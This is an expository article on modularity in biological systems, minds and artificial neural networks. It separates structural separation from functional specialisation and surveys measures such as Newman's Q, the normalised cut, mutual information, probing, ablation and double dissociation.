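# Modularity in organisms, machines and neural networks: structural separation and functional specialisation

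## Two meanings of modularity

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that can be treated separately. Engineers speak of modular computers and furniture, biologists of modules in bodies and gene networks, psychologists of a modular mind, and artificial intelligence researchers of modules in neural networks, the trained programs on which most current AI systems run. Some call a system modular because its parts have many internal connections and few to each other, others because different parts do different jobs. Definitions often combine the two meanings. For example, *The modular mind and psychiatry* describes modules in the widest sense as interacting units that are functionally specialised and semi-independent, as if a part with its own job must also be largely separate from the rest.

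Structural separation and functional specialisation often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. But clearly separated clusters in a wiring diagram may not have different jobs, and a part may depend on others even if injuring it takes away one ability.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that complex systems as different as molecules, firms and organisms tend to be hierarchies, made up of subsystems that are themselves made up of smaller subsystems. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, credits the paper with combining complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability, four ideas that later work still uses.

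Simon began his argument with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. They make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them both, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he must start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the current group.

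Let *p* be the probability of an interruption while either man is adding a single part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, which has probability (1 − *p*)^1000. With *p* = 0.01, that is about 44 in a million. Hora needs to add only ten parts without interruption, and 0.99^10 is about nine in ten. However, he has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (a hundred small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Simon took into account the number of assemblies, the number of attempts and the work lost at each interruption, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long.

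Simon's ratio is roughly twice too high. He counted five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when an interruption occurs, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The expected number of additions needed for an unbroken run of *n* is ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p*. This gives about 2.3 million additions for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio near 2,000.

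The factor of two matters much less than the choice of *p*. At one interruption per thousand additions, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, since his method takes 1,110 additions and Tempus's takes 1,000. Stable subassemblies add a small, fixed amount of work but save more than that, sometimes far more, when something keeps disturbing the process.

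Simon warned against taking the number seriously. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to arise depends on how many stable intermediate forms lie on the way to it. He applied this to evolution, where there is no watchmaker and stable combinations last longer than unstable ones. The parable leaves out what the subassemblies are for. Hora's groups only have to hold together on the bench, and the arithmetic would be the same if one group contained half the winding mechanism and a piece of the dial. The parable is therefore an argument for parts that are stable by themselves, and it would take a further argument to show that those parts also have separate jobs.

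### Near-decomposability

Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

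The rates of heat flow between cubicles form a matrix with a row and a column for every cubicle. If the cubicles of each room are listed together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound ε. Simon stated that in systems with such a matrix, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. A module's interface is what passes between it and the rest of the system. Here it is very narrow, because only a room's average temperature matters for the rooms next to it.

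Structural separation generalises this picture to any network. It is the degree to which the network's parts are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. *Modularity in Biological Networks* reports that biologists have no agreed definition of a module but generally accept that it is a tightly connected part of a network. Structural separation is practical to measure because one can compute it from a list of connections, usually with Newman's score Q, without knowing what the network does.

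### Specialisation

Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part serves one function of the system and not the others. Some definitions of a module are based on function and don't require structural separation. *Reusable building blocks in biological systems* treats any set of elements that together perform one physiological function, such as the genes of a signalling pathway, as a functional module. This definition doesn't require the genes to have few links to other genes. The evolutionary psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, quoted at length in *Allocating structure to function*, go further and define a module by its specialisation.

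A module is a part of a system that someone has identified by a stated criterion, which may be structural, functional or both. Everyday arrangements include all four combinations of structural separation and functional specialisation.

| Case | Example | Connections | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated and specialised | A hi-fi of separate components | Dense circuitry inside each box, a cable or two between boxes | The turntable reads the record, the amplifier strengthens the signal, the loudspeakers make the sound |
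| Separated only | A chain of village shops | Staff in one shop deal with each other all day and with the other shops once a week | Every shop sells the whole range of bread, stamps and nails |
| Specialised only | A small restaurant kitchen at its busiest, with two cooks on the grill and two on sauces | The cooks call out and hand things across the two pairs as often as within them | One pair grills and the other makes sauces |
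| Neither | Four people carrying a piano upstairs | Each shift of weight reaches all four | Any two of them lift, steer and balance just as the other two do |

Any claim of specialisation presupposes a list of functions. The village shops count as unspecialised only because the table is based on three functions: selling bread, selling stamps and selling nails. If the list were instead "supply the upper village" and "supply the lower village", each shop would be a perfect specialist, though nothing about the shops would have changed. In *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, Jaeger and Monk (2021) similarly argue that sorting an organism's traits by function assumes that the traits have separable functions, which they may not.

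"Function" is also ambiguous. Barrett and Kurzban mean the effects for which natural selection favoured a mechanism in the past, whereas Jaeger and Monk mean a trait's current contribution to the organism, whatever the trait's history. In the second sense, a wing's function is to provide lift. This sense is easier to apply to machines, because an investigator can switch off a part and see which abilities are lost (ablation).

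Structural separation also depends on what the investigator counts as a connection. The walls that divide Simon's building into rooms for heat might do little to stop sound. The investigator also sets the bound ε. In a gas or a liquid, a value of ε just below the strength of the bonds within molecules divides the system into molecules. A lower value would keep some molecules together in larger clumps, and a higher one would break molecules up. So separation comes in degrees, and modules can contain modules, as rooms contain cubicles. Some systems are nearly decomposable except for one part that is connected to everything. Simon had to make this exception for the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries.

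Specialisation is graded too, since a part may contribute mostly to one function and a little to another. It can also be nested. Reading, for example, can be split into recognising letters and recognising words. These finer functions may not match the finer divisions of the structure, even where the coarse ones match.

### Neural networks and their parts

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step belongs to a unit, or artificial neuron. The unit takes in several numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … , multiplies each by its own weight, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed curve *f*:

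*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The result *h* is the unit's activity. Units are arranged in layers, and the activity of one layer is the input to the next. In a recurrent network, a layer's activity also feeds back into the same layer at the next moment. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), for example, uses small recurrent networks to read handwritten digits, with the S-shaped function tanh as the curve. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps. Each step makes the network's answers to a set of examples slightly less wrong, without assigning a job to any unit.

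The weights of a layer form a matrix, as the heat flows in Simon's building do, so we can ask whether the large weights fall into blocks. We can also ask whether different parts of the network serve different abilities. In a network, a "part" can mean either a group of units or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the layer's activity that may each be spread over many units.

Directions in a network's activity, meaning weighted combinations of its units, can be specialised even when the units are not. Suppose that a network needs a quantity *a* for one task and a quantity *b* for another, and that training has left it with one unit whose activity is *a* + *b* and a second whose activity is *a* − *b*. Ablating either unit damages both tasks, so neither unit is specialised. But the sum of the two activities is 2*a* and their difference is 2*b*, so each task has its own direction. Removing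 only what the two units have in common leaves *b* and −*b*, which spoils the first task but not the second. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report that some trained networks are like this, and they argue that many verdicts of "not modular" are really about single units.

### Why it matters for understanding

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs in terms of its inputs and internal workings, in a form that people can follow. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), frontier systems have hundreds of billions of parameters (weights and constants), too many for anyone to hold in mind. If a network consisted of separable parts, an investigator could study it one part at a time.

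Dividing a problem into independent parts can greatly reduce the work. Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief searching blindly for the whole combination would have to try, on average, half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. Simon was writing about problem solving, but the same contrast applies to anyone taking apart a complicated machine. The total work grows by addition when the parts are independent, but can grow by multiplication when they are entangled.

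Simon thought near-decomposability was a major reason people can understand complex systems. He also recognised that systems without this structure may exist but go unnoticed, or at least unexplained, because tracing all their interactions is beyond human memory and calculation. This should particularly concern interpretability researchers, since the parts of a network they manage to explain may well be the parts that happened to be separable. Jaeger and Monk object that studying modules one by one and then combining the results assumes that each module behaves the same way in isolation as it does in place. They call this assumption brittle outside systems that engineers have designed to satisfy it. In a network of interacting genes, adding or removing one connection can change everything a small subnetwork is able to do.

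Researchers have had mixed success inferring structural separation from functional specialisation, or the reverse. Geneticists sorted mutant genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila* by the kind of defect each caused, and later found that these classes matched the layers in which the genes regulate one another, so a division by function had led them to a division in structure. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, however, a complete map of the neurons and their connections was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour, as He and colleagues recall. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that two halves of an artificial neural network could have considerable structural separation but hardly any functional specialisation.

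When can we infer specialisation from separation, or separation from specialisation, and when does either help us understand a system? A module is understandable if a person can describe its job and interface briefly and predict from that description what it does. Neither separation nor specialisation guarantees this. A well-separated part may still do something that takes a thousand pages to describe, and a part with a single, easily named job may depend on so much of the rest of the system that nobody can predict what it will do next without simulating the whole.

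## Measuring structural separation

To measure structural separation, an investigator first represents the system as a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs. In a gene network, the nodes can be genes and the edges regulatory links. In Simon's building, the nodes would be cubicles, and each edge would be weighted by the rate of heat flow between two of them. In brains and artificial networks, the nodes are usually neurons and the edges their connections. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, note that these connections have a direction, since signals pass from one neuron to the next, but that most researchers ignore it to keep the problem tractable.

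A small graph shows how the measures work. It is made of two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a single edge from C to D. It has seven edges, three in each triangle and one between them. A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it, so C and D have degree 3 and the other four nodes have degree 2. The obvious way to divide the graph in two is to cut the edge between C and D, and this division should score best on a measure of separation.

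### Newman's Q

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman scores a division of a network by whether fewer edges cross between groups than would be expected by chance. He explains that simply minimising the number of crossing edges fails because putting every node into one group leaves none. If that answer is ruled out, the division with the fewest crossing edges often just separates a single node from the rest.

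His score Q, which he introduced with Michelle Girvan in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, is a sum over the groups *s* of a division:

*Q* = Σ [*l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the number of edges in the graph, *l*ₛ is the number inside group *s*, and *d*ₛ is the total degree of the group's nodes. The first term is the fraction of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the fraction we would expect by chance if we cut every edge in the middle and rejoined the 2*L* loose ends at random. A share *d*ₛ/2*L* of the ends belongs to the group, so the probability that both ends of a new edge belong to it is (*d*ₛ/2*L*)².

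Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 ends, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Moving C into the other group lowers *Q* to 0.12. Grouping A and B with D, and C with E and F, gives −0.21, which means that fewer edges fall within groups than expected by chance. The undivided graph always has a *Q* of zero, because all of its edges fall inside the one group, as they would by chance.

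Newman tested the approach on a record of friendships in a karate club at an American university in the 1970s. Shortly after an observer recorded the friendships, the club split in two over a dispute. A division of the friendship graph that approximately maximises Q matched the two factions exactly.

### The normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, corrects the crossing-edge count differently. It divides the number of edges leaving each group by the total degree of the group's nodes, then adds up the results. Each triangle has one edge leaving and a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Low values mean good separation, the reverse of Q. Cutting off node A alone gives 2/2 + 2/12 ≈ 1.17, so a small group no longer scores well just because it has few edges. For graphs with weighted edges, both scores use total weights instead of counts.

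Because the n-cut adds one term for every group, it tends to grow with the number of groups. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 research training programme, illustrates this with a pack of 52 playing cards. Two cards share an edge if they have the same suit or the same face value, so each card has 12 edges within its suit and 3 to cards of other suits. The table compares four ways of dividing the pack. (The post prints 0.2 as the n-cut for suits, but by its own definition that is the contribution of one suit.)

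| Division of the pack | Groups | n-cut | n-cut per group | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and black | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Suits | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Face values | 13 | 10.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

A comment on the post suggests dividing the n-cut by the number of groups. This gives the probability that an edge leads out of the group if we pick a group at random and then one of its edge ends at random. But in the table, this version is still lower, and so better, for two colours than for four suits, and lowest for no division. Q is highest for the suits because its chance term penalises large groups. The n-cut is therefore safe only for comparing divisions into the same number of groups.

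The post's own solution is to call a number of groups natural if exactly one division into that many groups has the lowest n-cut. Four is natural for the cards, but two is not, because there are three equally good ways to pair up the suits. This test rules out a number only when divisions tie exactly for the lowest n-cut, which hardly ever happens in a graph with real-valued weights. Almost every number would therefore count as natural, a problem noted in the post.

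### Known faults of Q

Maximising Q can merge groups that are plainly distinct. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* describes a ring of 30 cliques, each with five nodes all joined to one another, and a single edge between neighbouring cliques. Treating every clique as a module gives a Q of 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q returns the wrong modules.

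The chance term causes this. The graph has 330 edges and each clique has a total degree of 22, so rejoining the edge ends at random would put 22 × 22 / 660 ≈ 0.73 edges between any two cliques. Neighbouring cliques have one edge between them, which is more than 0.73, so Q is higher when they are merged. With fewer than 22 cliques in the ring, Q would be higher when they are separate. Whether two neighbouring cliques count as one module or two therefore depends on how many others are in the ring, even if the pair and the edge between them stay the same.

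Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace the resolution limit to the assumption that an edge could lead to any node in the network. The limit disappeared when they spread the same weight of outside connections from each clique evenly over all the other cliques instead of just two neighbours. Real networks seldom connect so evenly, so some researchers have instead added an adjustable resolution parameter to Q. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested this change on artificial networks with known modules and found that often no setting of the parameter recovered them.

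High scores also arise by accident. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) studies graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of being joined. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2%, the best division typically has seven groups with about 36 internal edges each, compared with about eight each in a random division into seven groups. Its Q is around 0.5, well above the 0.36 of our two triangles. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some are bound to score well. Even a ring of 100 nodes, each joined only to its two neighbours, scores 0.8 when cut into ten equal arcs.

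We also cannot compare raw values of Q between networks of different shapes. A network of *m* equal groups with no edges between them has a Q of 1 − 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a correction for both this problem and the accidental scores. The correction subtracts the average Q of comparable random networks from the raw Q, then divides the result by the difference between that average and the highest attainable Q.

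Finally, a network may have many divisions with nearly the highest possible Q. Good and colleagues work this out for 20 equal groups with sparse connections between them. Merging any two groups lowers Q by at most 0.005, and such mergers produce at least 2¹⁹, or about half a million, divisions. In three real metabolic networks, they found that high-scoring divisions differed in the sizes of their largest modules and in which molecules those modules contained. The list of modules is therefore less reliable than the score. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* makes the same distinction, and argues that having many near-best divisions matters little if one only wants to know how modular a network is. However, one needs a reliable list to study what each module does.

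### Clusterability of trained networks

Daniel Filan and colleagues applied the n-cut to artificial networks around 2020. They treated each unit as a node and used the absolute value of each connection's weight as the edge weight, so a connection of −2 counted the same as one of +2. They then used an algorithm to look for the division into a fixed number of groups with the lowest n-cut, and called a network clusterable if that n-cut was low.

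A low n-cut, like a high Q, can arise by chance, so the choice of comparison matters. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one isn't enough, because training typically leaves a few large weights among many small ones, and a graph with a few strong edges may be easier to cut wherever those edges are. A stricter test compares the trained network with copies of itself whose weights have been randomly shuffled. The copies have the same weights in different places, so any difference in n-cut must come from the arrangement.

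*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports results for multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. After training and pruning, which removes the weakest connections, the networks were more modular than untrained ones, and often significantly more modular than random networks made by shuffling the same sparse set of weights. They were much more modular if training had included dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. "Significantly" here is relative to the scatter among the random networks. A network can be more modular than nearly all its shuffled copies and still have a large share of its connection weight running between groups, so this is evidence of non-random arrangement but much weaker evidence of anything like Simon's insulated rooms.

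The group's follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the result beyond pruned networks. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than shuffled ones. Changes to the training procedure could raise clusterability further with little loss of accuracy.

Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. A network that memorised the labels was as clusterable as one trained on handwritten digits, but one that failed to memorise them wasn't particularly clusterable. Noise has no natural parts for the clusters to match. Clusters in the weights therefore seem to accompany successful learning of any kind, and we can't take them as evidence that a network has divided a problem into its natural parts.

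*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* now opens with a note that *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* have superseded it. The latter went beyond measuring the wiring by also grouping units whose activities rise and fall together, even where no weight connects them directly.

### Whether a weight graph is the right object

In a road network, an edge is a road, and a wider road can carry more traffic. The size of a weight in a neural network is a less reliable measure of how strongly two units are connected. Many networks use units called ReLUs, whose curve *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its constant by a positive number *c*, its activity is also multiplied by *c*. If we then multiply its outgoing weights by 1/*c*, the units after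 it receive the same input as before. The network still gives the same answer to every input, although the edge weights in its graph have changed.

The effect on the n-cut can be large. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. The first hidden unit reads only the first input and feeds the first output. The second hidden unit adds both inputs and feeds the second output. There are five connections, all of weight 1, and only one of them crosses between the upper track and the lower one. The n-cut between the tracks is 0.4. Now rescale the second hidden unit:

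| Scaling of the second hidden unit | Weight of the crossing connection | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming × 0.1, outgoing × 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| None | 1 | 0.40 |
| Incoming × 10, outgoing × 0.1 | 10 | 1.05 |

In all three versions, the second output depends on the first input to exactly the same extent. Adopting a convention, such as rescaling every unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size, would make the score well defined, but it wouldn't show that this convention, rather than another, captures how much the parts of the network affect each other.

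The weight graph has other faults that no convention about scale would fix. It leaves out the constants, although a constant can decide whether a unit is ever active. Suppose a ReLU unit has ten incoming weights of 1, each from a unit whose activity lies between 0 and 1, and a constant of −100. Its total is always negative, so its activity is always zero, but the graph still includes all of its connections at full strength.

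Connections can also cancel each other out. If two units in one module always have the same activity, and a unit in another module receives one with weight +5 and the other with weight −5, the graph has two strong edges between the modules, but their combined contribution is always zero. Switching off just one of the two units would still have an effect, so a claim that one module has no influence on another must specify what can be changed.

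### Measuring information instead

These problems suggest measuring what passes along the connections. Information theory offers a unit for this, the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is what remains of it once we know *X*. Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann, in *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, use mutual information between two parts of a system as a measure of their coupling. If it is zero, they call the parts separable. If it equals all the uncertainty about the first part, that part is non-decomposable, since the state of the second part settles everything about it. Most systems would fall somewhere between.

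One test of the measure used four switches in two pairs. At each step, every switch takes on the state of a randomly chosen switch, possibly itself. A coupling strength *c* sets how often it copies from the other pair, from never at *c* = 0 to as often as from its own pair at *c* = 1. The system was run 100,000 times for each of several values of *c*, and the states in which it settled were recorded. With no coupling, the two switches in each pair come to agree, but the pairs are independent and so share no information. With full coupling, all four switches usually end up the same, and the pairs share about one bit.

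The measure also distinguished a good division from a bad one. When Polani and colleagues put one switch from each pair into each group, the two groups shared almost two bits at low coupling, because each nearly duplicated the other. As *c* approached 1, the two divisions became indistinguishable, which is correct because at *c* = 1 the pairs no longer differ from any other two switches.

For neural networks, mutual information between the activities of two parts avoids the faults of the weight graph. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the mutual information, and a unit that is always at zero contributes none. But mutual information can be high between two unconnected parts if they share an input. For example, if units B and C each copy the same coin toss, C's activity can be predicted exactly from B's, so they share a full bit even though nothing has passed between them. This is a serious fault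 because parts of a trained network nearly always have some input in common.

In an ordinary network without random elements, we can't correct for this by counting only the information that B and C share once the input is known. The input fixes the activity of every unit, so the corrected measure is zero for every pair of parts, even when one relies completely on the other. If B works out whether a large number is prime and passes the result to C, C has received something useful, but the corrected measure is still zero because the number already determines the answer.

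McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery proposed measuring mutual information under intervention. One runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. Then one runs it again on the same inputs, but sets B to values drawn from that record at random, without regard to the input, and observes C. The measure is the information that these imposed values carry about C:

*I*(*B* → *C*) = Σ *P*(*b*) *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) log₂ [*P*(*c* | do(*b*)) / *P*′(*c*)]

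The sum runs over all values *b* and *c*. The notation do(*b*) means that someone has set B to *b*, and *P*′(*c*) is the overall frequency of *c* during the interventions. If B and C merely copy the same coin flip, changing B does not affect C and the measure is zero. If C takes B as an input, the measure is usually positive.

If we pool all the inputs before calculating, the measure can be zero even when B affects C. Let the input be a coin toss again, let B copy it, and let C be 1 when B differs from the input and 0 otherwise. For any given input, flipping B flips C. Across all inputs, however, C is 1 half the time whichever value we impose on B, so the pooled measure is zero. Calculating the information separately for each input and then averaging gives the correct answer of one bit. Random values of B can also put the network into states that no real input produces, and we may learn little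 about its normal operation from its behaviour in those states.

McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery proposed this measure without proof that it was the right one, and had checked it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were unsure which values to impose on B, and how to treat parts that extend over several layers and exchange information in both directions. They also needed a way to turn the information exchanged between two parts into a score for a whole network. They tentatively suggested finding the division with the least exchange and comparing it with the average over all divisions. This has the same problem as counting crossing edges, since a part with only one or two units will exchange little information whatever it does, and they left open how to weight the score against such divisions. A large network also has too many divisions to try them all, so one would have to sample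 them or guide the search with something faster to compute, perhaps even the weight graph itself.

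## Testing for functional specialisation

An investigator testing for functional specialisation has to choose whether "function" means a part's current contribution or the effects for which it was selected. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins explained the first sense by causal role, so that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to explain. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping helps explain how oxygen reaches the tissues.

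A part can have a function in one sense but not the other. Parts of a literate adult's brain contribute to reading, but people have been writing for only about five thousand years, probably too short a time for natural selection to have shaped a region for it. Natural selection did shape eyes for seeing, but an eye that has been blind from birth contributes nothing to sight. In a neural network, training takes the place of selection, so we could say that a unit is for whatever made training settle on its weights. Experiments on a trained network, however, show only what its parts do now. They therefore test causal role, and their results depend on which capacity the investigator wants to explain. Even the heart's thumping has a function if the investigator wants to explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve.

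### Fodor's modules and weaker ones

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a much more demanding account of mental modules, listing nine features. A module accepts only certain kinds of input, runs automatically, works fast and gives simple outputs. It doesn't use information held elsewhere in the mind, and the rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It has fixed neural circuitry, develops in a regular sequence and breaks down in characteristic ways. Fodor required modules to have these features only to an interesting extent, so Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), treats them as a cluster that a component can have to varying degrees.

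The two most discussed features are domain specificity, a restriction on the inputs a module processes, and encapsulation, a restriction on the outside information it can use. A radiologist who reads only chest X-rays is domain-specific. If she also reads them without seeing the patients' notes, she is encapsulated. The standard evidence for encapsulation in vision is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system seems unable to use what the person knows. An encapsulated module can still send its results widely, because encapsulation limits only what comes in through its interface.

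Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but that reasoning was not, because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe. Massive modularity theorists, who think that reasoning also consists of modules, need a weaker notion of a module. Barrett and Kurzban rely on functional specialisation alone. Peter Carruthers, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), allows a module to draw on any of the mind's information, as long as it consults only a small part at a time. These theorists care more about separate modifiability, meaning that evolution, learning or injury can change one module without changing the others. According to *Allocating structure to function*, advocates of modular brains also claim that natural selection has to work on subsystems of this kind.

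The definition affects which test to use. Béna and Goodman link domain specificity to recordings of activity, which can show what a part responds to. They link separate modifiability to lesions, which can show whether other parts still work without the lesioned part.

### Selectivity, probing and ablation

A selectivity test compares a part's activity across different inputs. In probing, the investigator freezes the network and trains a small separate program, the probe, to recover information from a part's activity. The third test, ablation, switches the part off. The part may be a group of units, a subspace, or a set of weights picked out by a learned mask.

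A small network can show how these tests give different results. Its task is to indicate whether two lamps, each on or off at random, are in the same state. Unit L copies the state of one lamp, and another unit copies the state of the other. Unit M and its duplicate each compute from these copies whether the lamps match. The output unit receives signals from both but needs only one of them. Unit K is always active, and the output unit cannot fire without it. Unit U also computes whether the lamps match, but no other unit receives its signal.

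| Unit | Responds differently to matching lamps | Accuracy of a probe on this unit | Accuracy of the network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (copies one lamp) | No | 50% | 50% |
| M (detects a match, has a duplicate) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| K (always active) | No | 50% | 50% |
| U (detects a match, nothing reads it) | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the ablation results contradict those of the other two tests for every unit. U carries the answer but does not help produce it. Béna and Goodman repeat Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's comparison to a speedometer, which shows a car's speed but little about what makes the car move.

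Selectivity also depends on the inputs tried. If the investigator leaves the second lamp on throughout, L is active exactly when the lamps match, so it looks like a match detector. Probes have a different weakness: a probe may compute the property itself. Given L and the unit that copies the other lamp, a powerful enough probe can detect a match with perfect accuracy, although neither unit compares the lamps. A weak probe can miss information that is present in a form it cannot decode.

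Ablating M alone does not reveal its role because M has a duplicate, and performance would fall to chance only if both were removed. Ablation does show that K is necessary for the lamp task, but K would be just as necessary for any other task that used the same output unit. Someone who tested only the lamp task could mistake K for a specialist, so an ablation study of specialisation also has to include tasks that removing a specialist should not impair.

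Results can also change with the state of the system. According to *Allocating structure to function*, a type of sensory neuron called ASH is responsible for almost all avoidance of the odour octanol in well-fed *C. elegans*, but after an hour of starvation it shares this job with two other types. Removing ASH should therefore impair avoidance much more in a fed worm than in a hungry one.

Researchers studying people usually have to rely on accidental brain damage. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* notes that strokes follow the layout of blood vessels, so regions that share a blood supply tend to be damaged together, and a deficit caused by losing one region can be wrongly attributed to another whose loss was harmless. Damage can also disrupt a distant, intact region. In an artificial network, researchers can choose the lesion and apply the other tests to the same network.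 Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by probing, by ablation, and by correlating a module's activity across trials in which one digit stayed the same and the other changed. The three measures showed similar trends in their networks.

### Double dissociation

A double dissociation involves two lesions and two tasks. The table gives the reading accuracy that Bullinaria reports for two brain-injured patients, CAV and PW, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). Concrete words name things such as ropes, and abstract words name things such as roles.

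| Patient | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

CAV reads abstract words better, and PW reads concrete words better. Compare an invented patient who has only one impairment:

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 99% | 95% |
| After the injury | 96% | 50% |

Losing the ability to read rare words after an injury does not show that a separate part of the mind reads them. Rare words are harder, so a general weakening of a single reading system would affect them first. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a damaged knee that allows someone to walk but not to run, which would not show that the knee is only for running.

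Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 to deal with this problem. Damage to the temporal lobes impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, perhaps only because sight was more vulnerable. Teuber wanted evidence that a lesion elsewhere impaired touch but not sight.

Tim Shallice later showed that damage to a single system can produce two opposite impairments. Suppose that accuracy on task A stays at 95% until half the system is lost, then drops to 10%, while accuracy on task B falls by one percentage point for every per cent of the system lost. A patient who has lost 30% of the system scores 95% on A and 70% on B, and a patient who has lost 70% scores 10% on A and 30% on B. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both. Shallice proposed comparing the two patients on each task. If they differ only in how much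 of one system they have left, and losing more of it never improves performance, the patient with more left must do at least as well on both tasks. CAV did better than PW on abstract words and PW did better than CAV on concrete words, so a difference in the amount of damage to one system cannot explain their scores.

### From double dissociation to modules

Davies sets out several assumptions behind the use of such evidence. Together with Shallice's requirement, they give an argument of this form:

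1. Lesion X leaves task A worse off than lesion Y does, and lesion Y leaves task B worse off than lesion X does.
2. The mind consists of somewhat independent components.
3. Before the lesions, both patients had the same components (universality).
4. A lesion can weaken or remove components but cannot add any, and the undamaged ones work as before (subtractivity).
5. Weakening a component never improves performance on a task.
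6. Therefore, the lesions are not just different amounts of damage to one component.
7. The best explanation is that they damaged different components, one more important for task A and the other for task B.

The final step is an inference to the best explanation, and Davies denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on anything stronger. Several arrangements would fit the evidence. The two tasks may use entirely separate systems, or systems that share some components. They may even use exactly the same components, if task A puts heavier demands on one and task B on another.

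Two memory patients show how informative the method can be. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. Surgery left patient HM unable to store new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. The theory could explain this as damage to the later stage. Patient KF, by contrast, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. His case alone was enough to challenge the theory, which implied that damage to short-term memory would also impair new learning. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that KF had this combination, Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. The case led psychologists towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

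### Counterexamples

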